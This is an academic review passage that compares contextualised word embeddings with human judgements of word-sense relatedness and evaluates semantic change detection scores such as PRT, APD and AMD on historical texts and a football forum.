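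The models were more likely to mistake a same-sense pair for a different-sense pair than the reverse. With the list, they recognised 95.4 per cent of the pairs with different senses but only 73.8 per cent of those with the same sense. In a version with finer senses, human annotators agreed with the model in 76 of 140 sampled "errors". The models often drew a distinction that was real but finer than the dictionary's, for example between a club people join for sport and a club that makes administrative decisions.

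None of these scores measures the vector at the ambiguous word. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* points out that a correct answer to a prompt does not show whether the underlying geometry separates senses. By the time a model answers, it has processed the whole passage and the list of definitions, and may have reasoned about them at length. A left-to-right model can therefore answer correctly even when the clue comes after the ambiguous word, too late to affect that word's vector.

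Philippov and colleagues also trained a small system, Glite LENS, that computes one vector for the usage and one for each dictionary definition, then picks the definition with the closest vector. It scored 83.6 on the test where averages of BERT's vectors had scored 73.5. They trained it on a version of SemCor that newer language models had relabelled, so it learned to arrange its vectors by sense. Its score therefore does not show how a model without such training arranges them.

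## Comparisons with human judgements of meaning

In a sense list, two uses of a word have either the same sense or different ones. People can also judge how closely two meanings are related. Most would rate chicken the animal and chicken the meat as more closely related than a flying bat and a baseball bat, but WordNet lists each pair only as two senses. Researchers can therefore use human ratings to test whether the distance between two vectors grows with the difference in meaning.

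The distances between BERT's vectors agree moderately well with human ratings of how related two uses of a word are. The distances distinguish pairs of unrelated meanings from other pairs fairly well, but follow degrees of relatedness among the senses of a polysemous word less closely. It is hard to tell how much of the agreement concerns meaning, because context affects both the vectors and the ratings.

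### Distances between senses

In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) asked 105 students to arrange a word's WordNet senses on a two-dimensional canvas, with related senses close together and unrelated ones far apart. Each sense came with a definition and an example sentence, and each student saw 14 of the 32 words. The researchers excluded one student for language background and ten for unreliable answers, then averaged the distances between senses across the remaining students. For BERT, they averaged the vectors of each sense's usages in SemCor and measured the cosine distances between these averages.

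The students' distances between senses had a rank correlation of 0.565 with BERT's, compared with 0.062 for random arrangements. The correlation was higher for verbs (0.623) than for nouns (0.487). Both the students and BERT placed homonymous senses further apart than polysemous ones. A classifier trained on BERT's vectors separated homonymous senses almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.992, compared with 0.752 for polysemous senses.

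On the 20 words with enough data, how often the classifier confused two senses had a correlation of 0.649 with human judgements of how related the senses were, compared with 0.518 for cosine. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because the first uses all the entries in each table, apparently including each sense paired with itself. Still, the comparison suggests that the vectors contain information about relatedness that cosine partly obscures.

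These distances are between averages, so they describe how senses relate but not how individual usages do. Differences in topic could also explain some of the distances, such as the one between "table" as furniture and "table" as a set of data.

### Newspapers, magazines and beer

Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, compared individual usages. They wrote short sentences for 28 nouns, with each sentence bringing out one sense. For example, "newspaper" was an organisation in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", an object in "The newspaper lies on the kitchen table" and information in "The newspaper wasn't very interesting". Some of the nouns also had an unrelated meaning. Online workers used a slider to rate how similar the noun's meaning was in two sentences.

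The table shows the average similarity, where 1 means identical, and each model's correlation with the human ratings. The word2vec baseline averages the static embeddings of all the words in a sentence.

| Measure | Polysemes, same sense | Polysemes, different senses | Homonyms, same meaning | Homonyms, different meanings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.17 | |
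| word2vec | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| ELMo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| BERT-base | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

BERT-large's similarity scores cover a much narrower range than people's, but the drops for related senses and unrelated meanings are in similar proportion. The average human score drops by 0.16 for a related sense and 0.79 for an unrelated meaning, a ratio of about one to five. In BERT-large the drops are 0.04 and 0.27, a ratio of about one to seven.

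The correlations depend heavily on which words the test includes. In an earlier study by Haber and Poesio, which had no homonyms, BERT-base's correlation with the ratings was only 0.21. They attribute the later improvement partly to more and cleaner data, and partly to the homonyms, which add pairs at the low end of the scale. When a test includes homonyms, a model can score well by separating unrelated meanings from the rest, even if it ranks the related senses poorly.

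Haber and Poesio checked whether nouns with the same set of related senses show the same pattern of similarities between those senses. In the human ratings, the patterns for "newspaper" and "magazine" had a correlation of 0.89. In BERT-large the correlation was 0.65, which, with so few sense pairs, fell just short of statistical significance. Across all such comparisons, the correlation was 0.53 for people and 0.27 for BERT-large.

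They also clustered BERT-large's vectors. The best-performing settings produced an average of 3.5 or 4.2 clusters per noun, depending on the method, more than the traditional number of senses. For "newspaper", the organisation and object uses fell into separate clusters, but the information uses were divided between them. Uses of "magazine" formed four clear clusters, one for each of its three related senses and one for its unrelated meaning.

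Clustering worked consistently well for nouns that alternate between animal and meat ("lamb"), food and event ("lunch"), or process and result ("construction"). It consistently failed for drinks such as "beer" and "milk", which can also refer to the container. Haber and Poesio found no common pattern of similarities among these nouns, so the traditional division may partly explain the failure.

They had to leave out GPT-2, which cannot use later words, because every sentence began with "The" and the noun.

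### "Bark" and "shade"

In *Shades of meaning*, Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) collected about 2.6 million passages, each roughly 100 words long, for 641 English words, and measured how far apart BERT-large's vectors for each word were. The vectors were more spread out for ambiguous words than for unambiguous ones. But they seemed to be more spread out for polysemous words than for homonymous ones, the opposite of what one would expect if spread measured the distance between meanings. Cevoli and colleagues warn that spread alone does not show that distant vectors represent different meanings.

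They therefore examined 500 passages containing "bark" and 500 containing "shade". They labelled each passage with the word's Italian translation rather than a dictionary sense, because Italian has different words for a dog's bark (*abbaio*) and a tree's (*corteccia*). Merging near-synonyms left two labels for "bark" and 14 for "shade". Three English speakers checked the labels.

The average cosine for "bark" was 0.57 within a meaning and 0.49 between meanings, compared with 0.55 and 0.51 for "shade". Plots of the vectors showed two largely separate groups for "bark" and many overlapping ones for "shade". A classifier trained on half the passages correctly identified the meaning in 94 per cent of the other half for "bark" and 74 per cent for "shade". With labels from the human raters, its accuracy was 98 and 84 per cent, so the result does not depend on any similarity between BERT and the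 translation software.

This fits the idea that homonymous meanings occupy distinct regions while polysemous senses blend into one another. But the evidence comes from only two words, and the classifier could have relied on the passage's topic.

### Changing a single word

For *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) wrote four sentences for each of 112 ambiguous words, two for each of two meanings, in most cases changing only one word between sentences. The sentences for "bat" are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". Trott and Bergen used two dictionaries to decide which uses had the same sense and which senses were homonymous. Then 77 students rated how related the uses in each pair were, from 0 to 4.

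The median rating was 4 for pairs with the same sense, 2 for polysemous senses and 0 for homonymous ones. Cosine distance in BERT had a rank correlation of −0.58 with the average ratings, and in ELMo the correlation was −0.53 (negative because greater distance should mean less relatedness). An individual student's ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with those of the other students.

Both models placed uses with the same sense closer together, but they hardly distinguished homonymy from polysemy, unlike BERT in the study by Nair and colleagues. Trott and Bergen suggest that the natural sentences in SemCor may explain this difference. If so, the surrounding text accounted for part of the gap between homonymy and polysemy that Nair and colleagues found. Haber and Poesio's homonyms stood out in short sentences, but the wording of those sentences varied more.

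Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, repeated the experiment in Spanish with 102 nouns, 812 sentence pairs and 131 raters. In BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, the best layer had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings, compared with agreement of 0.77 among people. Layer 6 was best at separating pairs with the same sense from pairs with different senses. The last layer predicted the ratings best, though barely better than layer 7.

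### Does a sense boundary add anything to distance?

In both languages, the dictionary predicted the ratings better than the models did. The table shows the share of variance in the ratings (R²) that each predictor explains. The English model figure combines BERT and ELMo, and the English dictionary figure also uses the distinction between homonymy and polysemy.

| Language | Model distance | Dictionary | Both | Both, if the ratings reflect one graded quantity |
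|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Predictions based on model distance were also too low for pairs with the same sense and too high for pairs with clearly different senses. Trott and Bergen infer that people have sense categories, probably fuzzy ones, that shrink differences within a sense and exaggerate differences between senses.

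The last column, calculated for this report, shows that the figures do not require such categories. Suppose that people's ratings reflect a single graded quantity, and that model distance and the dictionary are both imperfect measures of it with unrelated errors. If they separately explain shares a and b of the variance, together they should explain

(a + b − 2ab) / (1 − ab).

The results are very close to the observed values. A dictionary boundary can therefore improve the predictions just because BERT's distance is a noisy measure of relatedness. Noise also explains the direction of the errors, because predictions from a noisy measure stay close to the average. They tend to be too low for pairs that people rate highly and too high for pairs that people rate low.

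Most same-sense pairs received the top rating, which is some evidence for categories. But the scale ran from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning", and these labels may have encouraged people to think in terms of categories. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, therefore used a task that does not mention relatedness. Students had to decide as quickly as possible whether a sentence made sense. For example, they might see "They liked the marinated lamb" and then "They liked the friendly lamb".

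The two experiments had 180 and 187 participants and used 104 of the earlier words. In the first, students judged the second sentence correctly 89.3 per cent of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9 per cent when it changed, and their correct answers took an average of 1,068 and 1,159 milliseconds respectively. A sense boundary predicted both speed and accuracy even after Trott and Bergen controlled for BERT's distance. Distance also predicted speed after they controlled for the boundary, but it did not predict accuracy. The second experiment gave the same pattern.

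Trott and Bergen conclude that people have a continuous space of meaning in which sense categories bring uses of the same sense closer together. Differences within a sense remain, since the distance between embeddings predicted how quickly people responded even when both uses had the same sense. Trott and Bergen found no sign that the boundary between senses mattered more for homonyms than for polysemes.

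Trott and Bergen also tried to reproduce the effect of the dictionary's boundary between senses without using a dictionary, by adjusting BERT's distances differently above and below a cutoff. With the best such rule, the adjusted distances had a correlation of −0.62 with the relatedness ratings, little better than the original distances. Using the dictionary's boundary instead of a cutoff gave a correlation of −0.77. Trott and Bergen take this to mean that the statistics of text, at least as models like BERT capture them, cannot account for sense categories.

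That conclusion seems too strong. Cosine reduces 768 coordinates to one number, and adjusting that number cannot restore the lost information. A classifier trained on the full vectors can often recover the sense. Standardisation, which improved agreement with human ratings of whole words, might also make the distances less noisy. The experiments show that a sense boundary predicts behaviour better than raw cosine does, but a better continuous measure might make the boundary unnecessary.

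A measure that includes perception and action might explain the effect of the sense boundary. For the same set of words, *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) compares how strongly different uses evoke the senses and bodily movement. Adding these differences to BERT's distance and the dictionary categories improved predictions of relatedness judgements. But when Trott and Bergen added a measure of this kind to their analysis, the effect of the sense boundary remained.

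### Larger models

Larger models tend to predict human ratings better, but they do not predict every measure better. Trott and Bergen found that BERT-large predicted relatedness ratings better than BERT-base but response times worse. Among the twelve models that Rivière and colleagues tested, the largest, a version of RoBERTa, came closest to the human ratings. None matched the ratings as closely as people agreed with one another, and the distances in all twelve had the same errors at sense boundaries.

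In an appendix, Rivière and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings agreed with people's ratings at least as closely as people agreed with each other, though the model made the same kind of error at sense boundaries. However, these ratings were answers to a prompt, not distances between vectors.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of eight models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with their vectors. When the models picked the words most similar to a given noun, their choices matched the similarities between their vectors better than their free associations did. How much the answers reveal about the vectors therefore depends on how the question is asked. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) finds only modest correlations between how typical people consider an item of its category and how central its vector is. But both studies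 concern whole words or concepts, not different uses of one word.

### Whether graded distance is a fault or a merit

If senses are abstractions from clusters of usages, as Kilgarriff holds, a vector that can change by degrees may describe meaning better than a label. The English ratings partly support this view. People rated the uses of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" as fairly closely related, and those of "atmosphere" in "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere" as much less so, although both pairs count as polysemous. Adding model distance to the dictionary categories raised the explained variance from 0.66 to 0.71, so the distances capture some differences that the categories miss.

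Alternatively, vectors and people may agree only because both respond to context. Changing one word at a time rules out most differences in topic and grammar, but the changed word is itself part of the context. Because "marinated" and "roasted" are similar words, they could make the two vectors for "lamb" similar, and reading one could make the other easier to read, even if the meaning of "lamb" played no part. The finding that distance predicts speed within a sense therefore fits either view.

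Haber and Poesio's word2vec baseline helps more in deciding between the two views. If similar surrounding words were enough to explain the agreement with human ratings, averaging those words' static embeddings should have predicted the ratings well. The correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.69 for BERT-large. Word2vec is a crude measure of context, but the difference is large enough to suggest that BERT's vectors capture something about how the context changes the noun's meaning.

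Contextualised embeddings also capture differences that people ignore. Rivière and colleagues first gave the models sentences without full stops, as the participants had seen them. Adding the full stops improved the models' predictions, and larger models did better only after this change. The full stops evidently changed the vectors enough to affect the results, even though they do not change whether *aceite* means cooking oil or motor oil.

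Graded distance is therefore useful when it reflects differences that people also notice, as with the uses of "lamb" and "atmosphere", but misleading when punctuation or wording moves the vectors apart without a change in meaning. Cosine distance combines both kinds of difference in one number, so a moderate distance between two uses of a word could mean that their senses are related or that only the wording differs.

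## Evidence from words followed across decades

Researchers can test vectors on old texts without labelling every usage, because dictionaries record roughly when words gained or lost senses. "Cell", for instance, came to mean a mobile phone around 2000. If vectors track senses, the vectors for "cell" from before and after that date should differ more than those from two earlier decades. Words that kept their meanings should show little difference. They call this task semantic change detection.

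Scores computed from contextualised embeddings rise for many real changes in meaning, and the best models now rank short lists of test words much as people do. But when researchers search a larger vocabulary, many of the highest-scoring words have changed only in topic, grammar or text source. No study has yet shown that the better models avoid this.

### Two scores for change

Both of the usual scores compare a word's vectors from an earlier period, a₁, …, aₘ, with its vectors from a later one, b₁, …, bₙ. PRT (short for "prototype") is the cosine distance between the two averages, ā and b̄:

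PRT = 1 − cos(ā, b̄).

Average pairwise distance (APD) compares every earlier usage with every later one:

APD = (1 / mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)).

Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, explain that, intuitively, PRT detects a shift in a word's dominant meaning and APD detects a shift in how many meanings it has. To see where each measure goes wrong, suppose that every usage with sense A has the vector (1, 0) and every usage with sense B has the vector (0, 1).

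| What happens to the word | Earlier usages | Later usages | PRT | APD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps one sense | all A | all A | 0 | 0 |
| It gains a common sense | all A | half A, half B | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| It gains a rare sense | all A | 90% A, 10% B | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| It keeps two senses | half A, half B | half A, half B | 0 | 0.50 |
| It swaps one sense for another | all A | all B | 1 | 1 |

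APD gives the same score to the word that gained a common sense and to the word that had two senses all along. PRT tells these apart but barely reacts to the rare new sense. When all the vectors have length 1, the two scores are related by

APD = 1 − |ā| · |b̄| · (1 − PRT).

The more a word's usages vary within a period, the more their embeddings cancel out and the shorter the average embedding becomes. APD is therefore high for any word with very varied usages, even if nothing changes between the periods.

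Most researchers test such scores on SemEval-2020 Task 1, a competition with texts from two periods in English, German, Swedish and Latin, and 31 to 48 test words per language. For the three modern languages, people rated how closely related a word's meanings were in pairs of usages. The organisers linked the rated usages in a network, used an algorithm to divide it into clusters and treated each cluster as a sense. A word's official score measures how differently its usages are distributed over these clusters in the two periods. Each system ranks the words by how much they changed, and its result is the rank correlation between its ranking and the official one.

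Neither score is best everywhere. With ELMo vectors, APD had a correlation of 0.605 for English and 0.560 for German, while PRT had 0.254 for English and 0.740 for German. Since nobody can know in advance which score will suit a new set of words, Kutuzov and colleagues averaged the two. The combined score had a mean correlation of 0.433 over five test sets, compared with 0.389 for APD, 0.386 for PRT and 0.361 for word2vec.

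### "Cell" and "virtual"

Kutuzov and colleagues then applied the combined score to the American texts from the 1960s to the 2000s that they had used to train their ELMo model. They took words from two English test sets, added a random sample of common words, and removed numerals, function words and words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. They scored the remaining 690 words on each of the four pairs of neighbouring decades, and the 2,760 scores averaged about 0.70.

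The scores for "cell" were 0.673, 0.669 and 0.672 for the first three pairs of decades and 0.695 for the last, from the 1990s to the 2000s. The timing of the rise fits the spread of the mobile-phone sense, whose usages formed a group of their own in the 2000s. But 0.695 is slightly below the mean for the whole study, so someone who looked only at the highest scores, and not at the word's own earlier ones, would have missed the change.

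"Virtual" is a clearer success. Before the 1990s it mostly meant "in effect, though not formally", with a minor sense in physics. In the 1990s people began to use it for things simulated on a computer. The score for the 1980s and 1990s was 0.769, which is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Unlike the senses of "cell", the old and new senses of "virtual" are related, so the method can also pick up a change in a polysemous word. But part of the jump may come from the set phrase "virtual reality", which made up almost a third of usages in the 1990s and occupied a corner of the plot. By the 2000s the phrase had fallen to 6 per cent of usages, although the computer sense was still common.

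In plots with visible clusters, at least 90 per cent of the usages sampled from each cluster had the same sense. However, this figure measures only the purity of each cluster, and the three grammatical clusters of "phone" also meet the threshold because the word has one sense throughout.

### The ten highest scores

None of the ten highest scores reflects a word simply gaining or losing a sense. The causes in the table follow the three classes that Kutuzov and colleagues propose.

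| Word | Decades compared | Score | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| banish | 1980s–1990s | 0.794 | Burst (a character's name) |
| designate | 1980s–1990s | 0.792 | Fluid contexts |
| mg | 1980s–1990s | 0.791 | Burst |
| progressive | 1990s–2000s | 0.782 | Fluid contexts |
| indirectly | 1990s–2000s | 0.780 | Burst |
| form | 1990s–2000s | 0.780 | Fluid contexts |
| subsequently | 1980s–1990s | 0.780 | Fluid contexts |
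| neutral | 1990s–2000s | 0.779 | Burst |
| traditionally | 1990s–2000s | 0.779 | Grammar |
| pointed | 1960s–1970s | 0.778 | Fluid contexts |

"Progressive" appears in such varied contexts that any two sets of its usages look different. Its scores for the three earlier pairs of decades were almost as high (0.781, 0.780 and 0.778), and usages from all five decades were spread evenly over the plot. The score is the average of APD and PRT. Kutuzov and colleagues compute PRT as 1 / cos(ā, b̄), where ā and b̄ are the average vectors for the two decades, so its minimum is 1. Since the APD for "progressive" was 0.56, an average of 0.782 requires a PRT of about 1.00, which means the average vectors for the 1990s and the 2000s had a cosine of at least 0.99. The average vector hardly moved, and nearly all of the word's high score comes from variation within each decade.

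A burst occurs when one decade's texts use a word in a context that is rare in the others. The plot for "indirectly" had a small 1990s cluster of sentences about executives who held shares "directly and indirectly". They came from one long 1994 article on insider trading. The 1990s texts contain 27 sentences with both "hold" and "indirectly", while the other four decades together contain one. The word's score rose for the pair of decades in which the article appeared and stayed high for the next pair, in which the article disappeared.

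The new context for "mg" lasted. Recipes began to list nutritional values, and "mg cholesterol" went from no occurrences before the 1990s to 128 in that decade and 123 in the next, but "mg" still meant milligram. "Neutral" rose in the 2000s because of "gender neutral", and the researchers leave open whether a new sense was emerging.

The verb "banish" has the highest score because the corpus includes nearly all of *The Standoff*, a 1996 novel by Chuck Hogan about a man named Banish. The researchers had converted all the text to lower case, so sentences such as "Banish smiled weakly at the sentiment" counted as usages of the verb. Keeping capital letters would have prevented this, but it would also separate "Apple" from "apple", which many studies of ambiguity treat as two senses of one word.

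The third cause is grammar. If "phone" became more common as an object and less common as a subject, its average vector would move towards the object cluster without any change in meaning. Kutuzov and colleagues offer "traditionally" as an actual case, because their 1990s texts have far fewer phrases like "traditionally male", in which it modifies an adjective. But its scores only weakly support this explanation. "Traditionally" had an APD of 0.55, close to that of "progressive", so its average vectors must also have had a cosine of about 0.99. A large shift between grammatical clusters would have moved the average further. Most of its APD probably comes from varied contexts too.

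The two scores go wrong in different ways, as expected from the invented example. Seven of the ten highest PRT scores were bursts, including the names Clayton, Brian and Ian. Nine of the ten highest APD scores belonged to words with fluid contexts. PRT also picked up a formatting error in the 1980s texts, which split "don't" into "don' t" about a hundred times as often as texts from the other decades did. It found one change that the researchers cautiously accept, in "immune", which became common in the phrase "immune system" in the 1980s and stayed common.

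### Static vectors, and what counts as an error

To find out whether older methods have the same weakness, Kutuzov and colleagues trained a separate word2vec model on each decade, rotated the models into alignment, and measured how far each word's vector had moved. Again, none of the top ten words looked like a real change of meaning. Nearly all were names, such as Jessica, Clayton and Josh. Only "banish" was also in the top ten of the combined ELMo score. Names are easy to filter out, while fluid contexts and grammatical shifts are harder. Word2vec gives each word only one vector per decade, so there are no individual usages to inspect for an explanation.

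Whether the ELMo results are errors depends partly on what a sense is. If senses are only clusters of usages, then Banish the character and the shareholders' "indirectly" were short-lived senses, and the method correctly reported them. Kutuzov and colleagues accept this, and add that without outside evidence, such as a historical dictionary, a purely distributional method cannot reliably tell a change of meaning from a change in the texts. That definition would justify the results for bursts, which form clusters, but not the result for "progressive", because no cluster of its usages appeared or disappeared.

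The study covers one language and one model, and its classes come from reading the results rather than from a separate annotation of all the words. It examines only the top of each ranking, so it does not show how common false alarms are further down. It also leaves out the opposite error, in which a word changes meaning but gets a low score, although "cell" suggests that such cases are not rare.

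### Comparing random halves of one decade

Kutuzov and colleagues suggest a control for words like "progressive", though they did not run it. The control would randomly split a word's usages from a single decade into two halves and compute the change score between them. If the halves differ as much as two decades do, the score reflects the word's usual variety rather than change.

The published scores allow a rough prediction of the result. If a word's vectors have similar lengths, the formula linking APD and PRT also gives the average distance between two usages from the same decade. The last column shows estimates of this distance, calculated for this report and averaged over the two decades being compared.

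| Word | Average distance across decades | Estimated distance within a decade |
|---|---|---|
| progressive | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| banish | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| mg | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The control would exclude "progressive", as intended, but it would keep "banish" and "mg", because their usages did differ between decades. The difference came from a novel in one case and a style of recipe in the other. Comparing random halves cannot reveal this, since each half of the 1990s would contain about half of the sentences about Banish.

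Assigning whole texts to one half or the other would catch more of these cases. All the sentences from *The Standoff* would then fall in the same half, and the two halves of the 1990s would differ at least as much as the 1980s and 1990s do. "Mg" would probably still pass if its recipes came from many separate texts, because even this stricter control cannot distinguish a new sense from a new genre.

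*Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) describes a related method, the permutation test, which checks whether the difference between periods is statistically significant. The test pools the usages from both periods, reassigns the period labels at random, recomputes the distance between the averages and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random distances that are at least as large as the real one. A further correction limits false discoveries across many words. The test assumes that usages are independent, but 27 sentences from one article are not, so a burst can easily appear significant.

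### Training on same-sense judgements

The largest improvement since then came from XL-LEXEME, which Cassotti and colleagues released in 2023. They further trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on labelled sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context task. The model computes a vector for each sentence separately, and training moves the two vectors together if the target word has the same sense in both sentences and apart if it does not. The model learns to ignore differences in grammar and topic that do not help it compare senses.

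Periti and Tahmasebi compared XL-LEXEME with three ordinary models on test words from eight languages. They also tested each step that leads to the official scores: rating pairs of usages, grouping usages into senses, and ranking words by change. The table gives averages over the languages available for each test.

| Test | BERT | XL-LEXEME |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human ratings of usage pairs | 0.36 | 0.57 |
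| Agreement with human-based sense clusters (adjusted Rand index) | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Purity of the sense clusters | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Ranking by change, using APD | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Ranking by change, using affinity propagation clusters | 0.18 | 0.22 |

XL-LEXEME's correlation with the ratings was almost as high as the agreement among raters (0.59). With APD, its ranking of the English words had a correlation of 0.886. The method of comparison also mattered. XL-LEXEME did worse with affinity propagation clusters than BERT did with APD. PRT's results were much closer to APD's, averaging 0.69 with XL-LEXEME and 0.41 with BERT.

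The same model can rank words well by how much their meanings changed and still group their usages poorly. A change score averages over many pairs of usages, which cancels out much of the error in individual distances, while a sense cluster depends on getting particular usages right. Periti and Tahmasebi conclude that a good ranking does not solve the problem of semantic change, because it shows how much a word changed but not which senses it gained or lost. GPT-4, which they tested only on English, showed the same pattern, scoring 0.818 for ranking and 0.340 for agreement with the sense clusters.

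XL-LEXEME's success is good evidence for the readout claim, since the model was trained on labels to arrange its vectors by sense. It is weaker evidence about what vectors mostly vary with when a model hasn't had this training. The test also suits XL-LEXEME particularly well, because the official scores come from human judgements of usage pairs, which are close to what it was trained to predict.

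In *Can Word Sense Distribution Detect Semantic Changes of Words?*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used senses explicitly. They compared each usage with ready-made sense vectors (the averages of labelled SemCor usages described in the first section), then measured how far the distribution of senses had shifted between the two periods. On the English test words, the correlation was 0.589, higher than for most earlier methods but well below the 0.757 they cite for XL-LEXEME.

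The method found a large shift in the senses of "plane" (0.221) and a small one for "pin" (0.027), in line with the human scores. But it ranked "risk" eighth for change out of 37 words, although "risk" had the lowest official score. Two WordNet senses of "risk" had appeared in the later texts, both very similar to senses in the earlier ones. A sense list can therefore produce false alarms of its own when it divides a word too finely.

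### Replacements, substitutes and definitions

A new sense is a further difficulty, because the model may never have seen the word used that way. Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, imitated this situation by replacing one word with another in SemCor sentences. For example, "chair" might replace "cat" in a sentence about a cat purring. They measured the cosine distance between the vectors of the original word and its replacement.

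When a synonym replaced a word in a sentence, its vector moved closer to the original word's vector in the later layers of BERT and two related models. The vectors of random replacements stayed about equally far away in every layer. If context alone determined the vector, these would have ended up close to the original too. The vector evidently kept much of what the model had learned about the replacement word, and one sentence was not enough to give that word a new sense.

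Periti and colleagues next simulated change in 46 words by making random replacements in the later of two sets of texts, with more replacements for some words than for others. PRT tracked the amount of change from the third layer of BERT onwards. A method that clustered the usages by affinity propagation did so in only a few layers, and its clusters did not correspond to the simulated change. The researchers think PRT succeeded because it measures how confused the model is. On this reading, a score can rise because a word appears in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a burst of unusual text, even if the vectors do not represent its new sense.

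They also applied replacement to real texts, inserting related words from WordNet and Wiktionary into a word's sentences and checking whether their distances from the original word differed between the two periods. If "land" has shifted between the meanings "property" and "country", words related to each meaning should fit its sentences differently over time. The correlation on the English test words averaged 0.674 and reached 0.741 with the best number of replacements, though choosing that number required the test answers. Unrelated replacement words still gave an average correlation of 0.542.

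In a variant, a language model proposes its own substitutes for the word in each sentence, and the score measures how little the substitutes from the two periods overlap. BERT reached 0.450, and Llama 2 reached 0.731 after training on examples of substitution. Like XL-LEXEME, Llama 2 did well after training that directed it towards meaning.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, proposed a different score, average minimum distance (AMD). For each usage, AMD takes the distance to the nearest usage in the other period, then averages these distances in both directions. In the invented example, AMD is 0.25 for the word that gained a common sense and 0 for the word that kept two senses, so it avoids APD's mistake. A second version, SAMD, pairs usages one to one, so it can detect changes in how common the existing senses are.

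With XL-LEXEME vectors and benchmarks in seven languages, the average correlation was 0.635 for APD and 0.643 for PRT. SAMD reached 0.694 after the researchers reduced the vectors to a few main components. Nearest-neighbour scores should help with words like "progressive", whose usages have similar counterparts in every decade. They don't protect against bursts, because the sentences about Banish have no close match in the 1980s, just as the first mobile-phone usages of "cell" had none.

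Goworek and Dubossarsky also tried to keep only differences that matter for meaning. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write definitions of each word, computed a vector for the word when placed before each definition, and described every usage by its distances from these vectors. This raised AMD's scores considerably with ordinary models, especially those trained on a single language. It lowered the scores of APD and PRT. With XL-LEXEME, AMD reached 0.640, about the same as the older scores on the full vectors. Definitions may filter out some contextual variance, but they add little to a model that already arranges its vectors by sense.

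### What a short test list can show

Many of these comparisons use 37 English words. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, calculate that a correlation of 0.5 on so few words has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.21 to 0.71. By the same formula, the interval for XL-LEXEME's 0.757 runs from 0.57 to 0.87. The correlations for replacements (0.741) and Llama 2 (0.731) are well inside that interval, so these three results do not establish which method is best.

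The official scores contain errors too. The English test covers "land" as a noun, but in its texts the verb in "without landing" is marked as that noun. The German word *Seminar* officially gained no sense and ranks 39th of 48 for change, although Phan-Tat and colleagues see strong evidence that its meaning moved from a university department to a course. Agreement between the raters was moderate, between 0.52 and 0.60 for the three modern languages.

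A method can also do fairly well here without any vectors for senses. In *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026), the same group compares the words grammatically linked to a target in each period, and their method outperforms a number of embedding methods. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) gets a similar result by tracking the kinds of situation described in sentences that contain the word. Changes in meaning usually bring changes in context, so a method that measures only context can score well on a list where most of the large changes in context reflect real changes in meaning.

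### Searching a whole vocabulary

Test lists also contain a far higher proportion of changed words than ordinary text does. Suppose a method flags 80 per cent of the words that changed and 5 per cent of those that did not. On a list where half the words changed, 94 per cent of the flagged words did change. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words of which 100 changed, the same method flags 80 words that changed and 495 that did not, so only 14 per cent of the flagged words changed.

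Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, ran such a search. They used English SemEval texts from the 19th and 20th centuries, and posts from 2011–2013 and 2017 on a Reddit forum about Liverpool Football Club. For each dataset, they took the 15 test words with the largest known changes and checked their positions in a ranking of the wider vocabulary. A perfect ranking would put them at an average position of 8. Among the methods tested, which included XL-LEXEME, the best average was 351 for the forum and 3,405 for SemEval.

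Some of the words ranked above them might also have changed in meaning without anyone having labelled them as changed. Umarova and colleagues therefore took the 15 highest-scoring words from several BERT methods, excluding proper names, and had people compare sentences containing them from the two periods. The table shows the percentage of these words that had changed in meaning.

| Method | SemEval English | Football forum |
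|---|---|---|
| PRT | 93.3 | 20.0 |
| PRT, compared with words of similar frequency | 93.3 | 40.0 |
| PRT, with a permutation test | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Clusters from affinity propagation | 93.3 | 53.3 |
| Predicted substitutes | 80.0 | 40.0 |

Most of the top words in the SemEval texts had really changed meaning, probably because so many words changed between the two centuries. On the forum, only three of PRT's top 15 words had. Umarova and colleagues suspect that many of the others kept their meaning while their contexts varied, like the bursts in the American texts. Including proper names would have made the list worse, since the discussion around a player such as Fernando Torres changes whenever he changes clubs.

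The permutation test raised the number of real changes found on the forum from three to eight, but it also rejected four of the 15 words with known changes, and the average position of all 15 worsened from 547 to 3,396. On the SemEval texts, it lowered the share of real changes at the top of the ranking.

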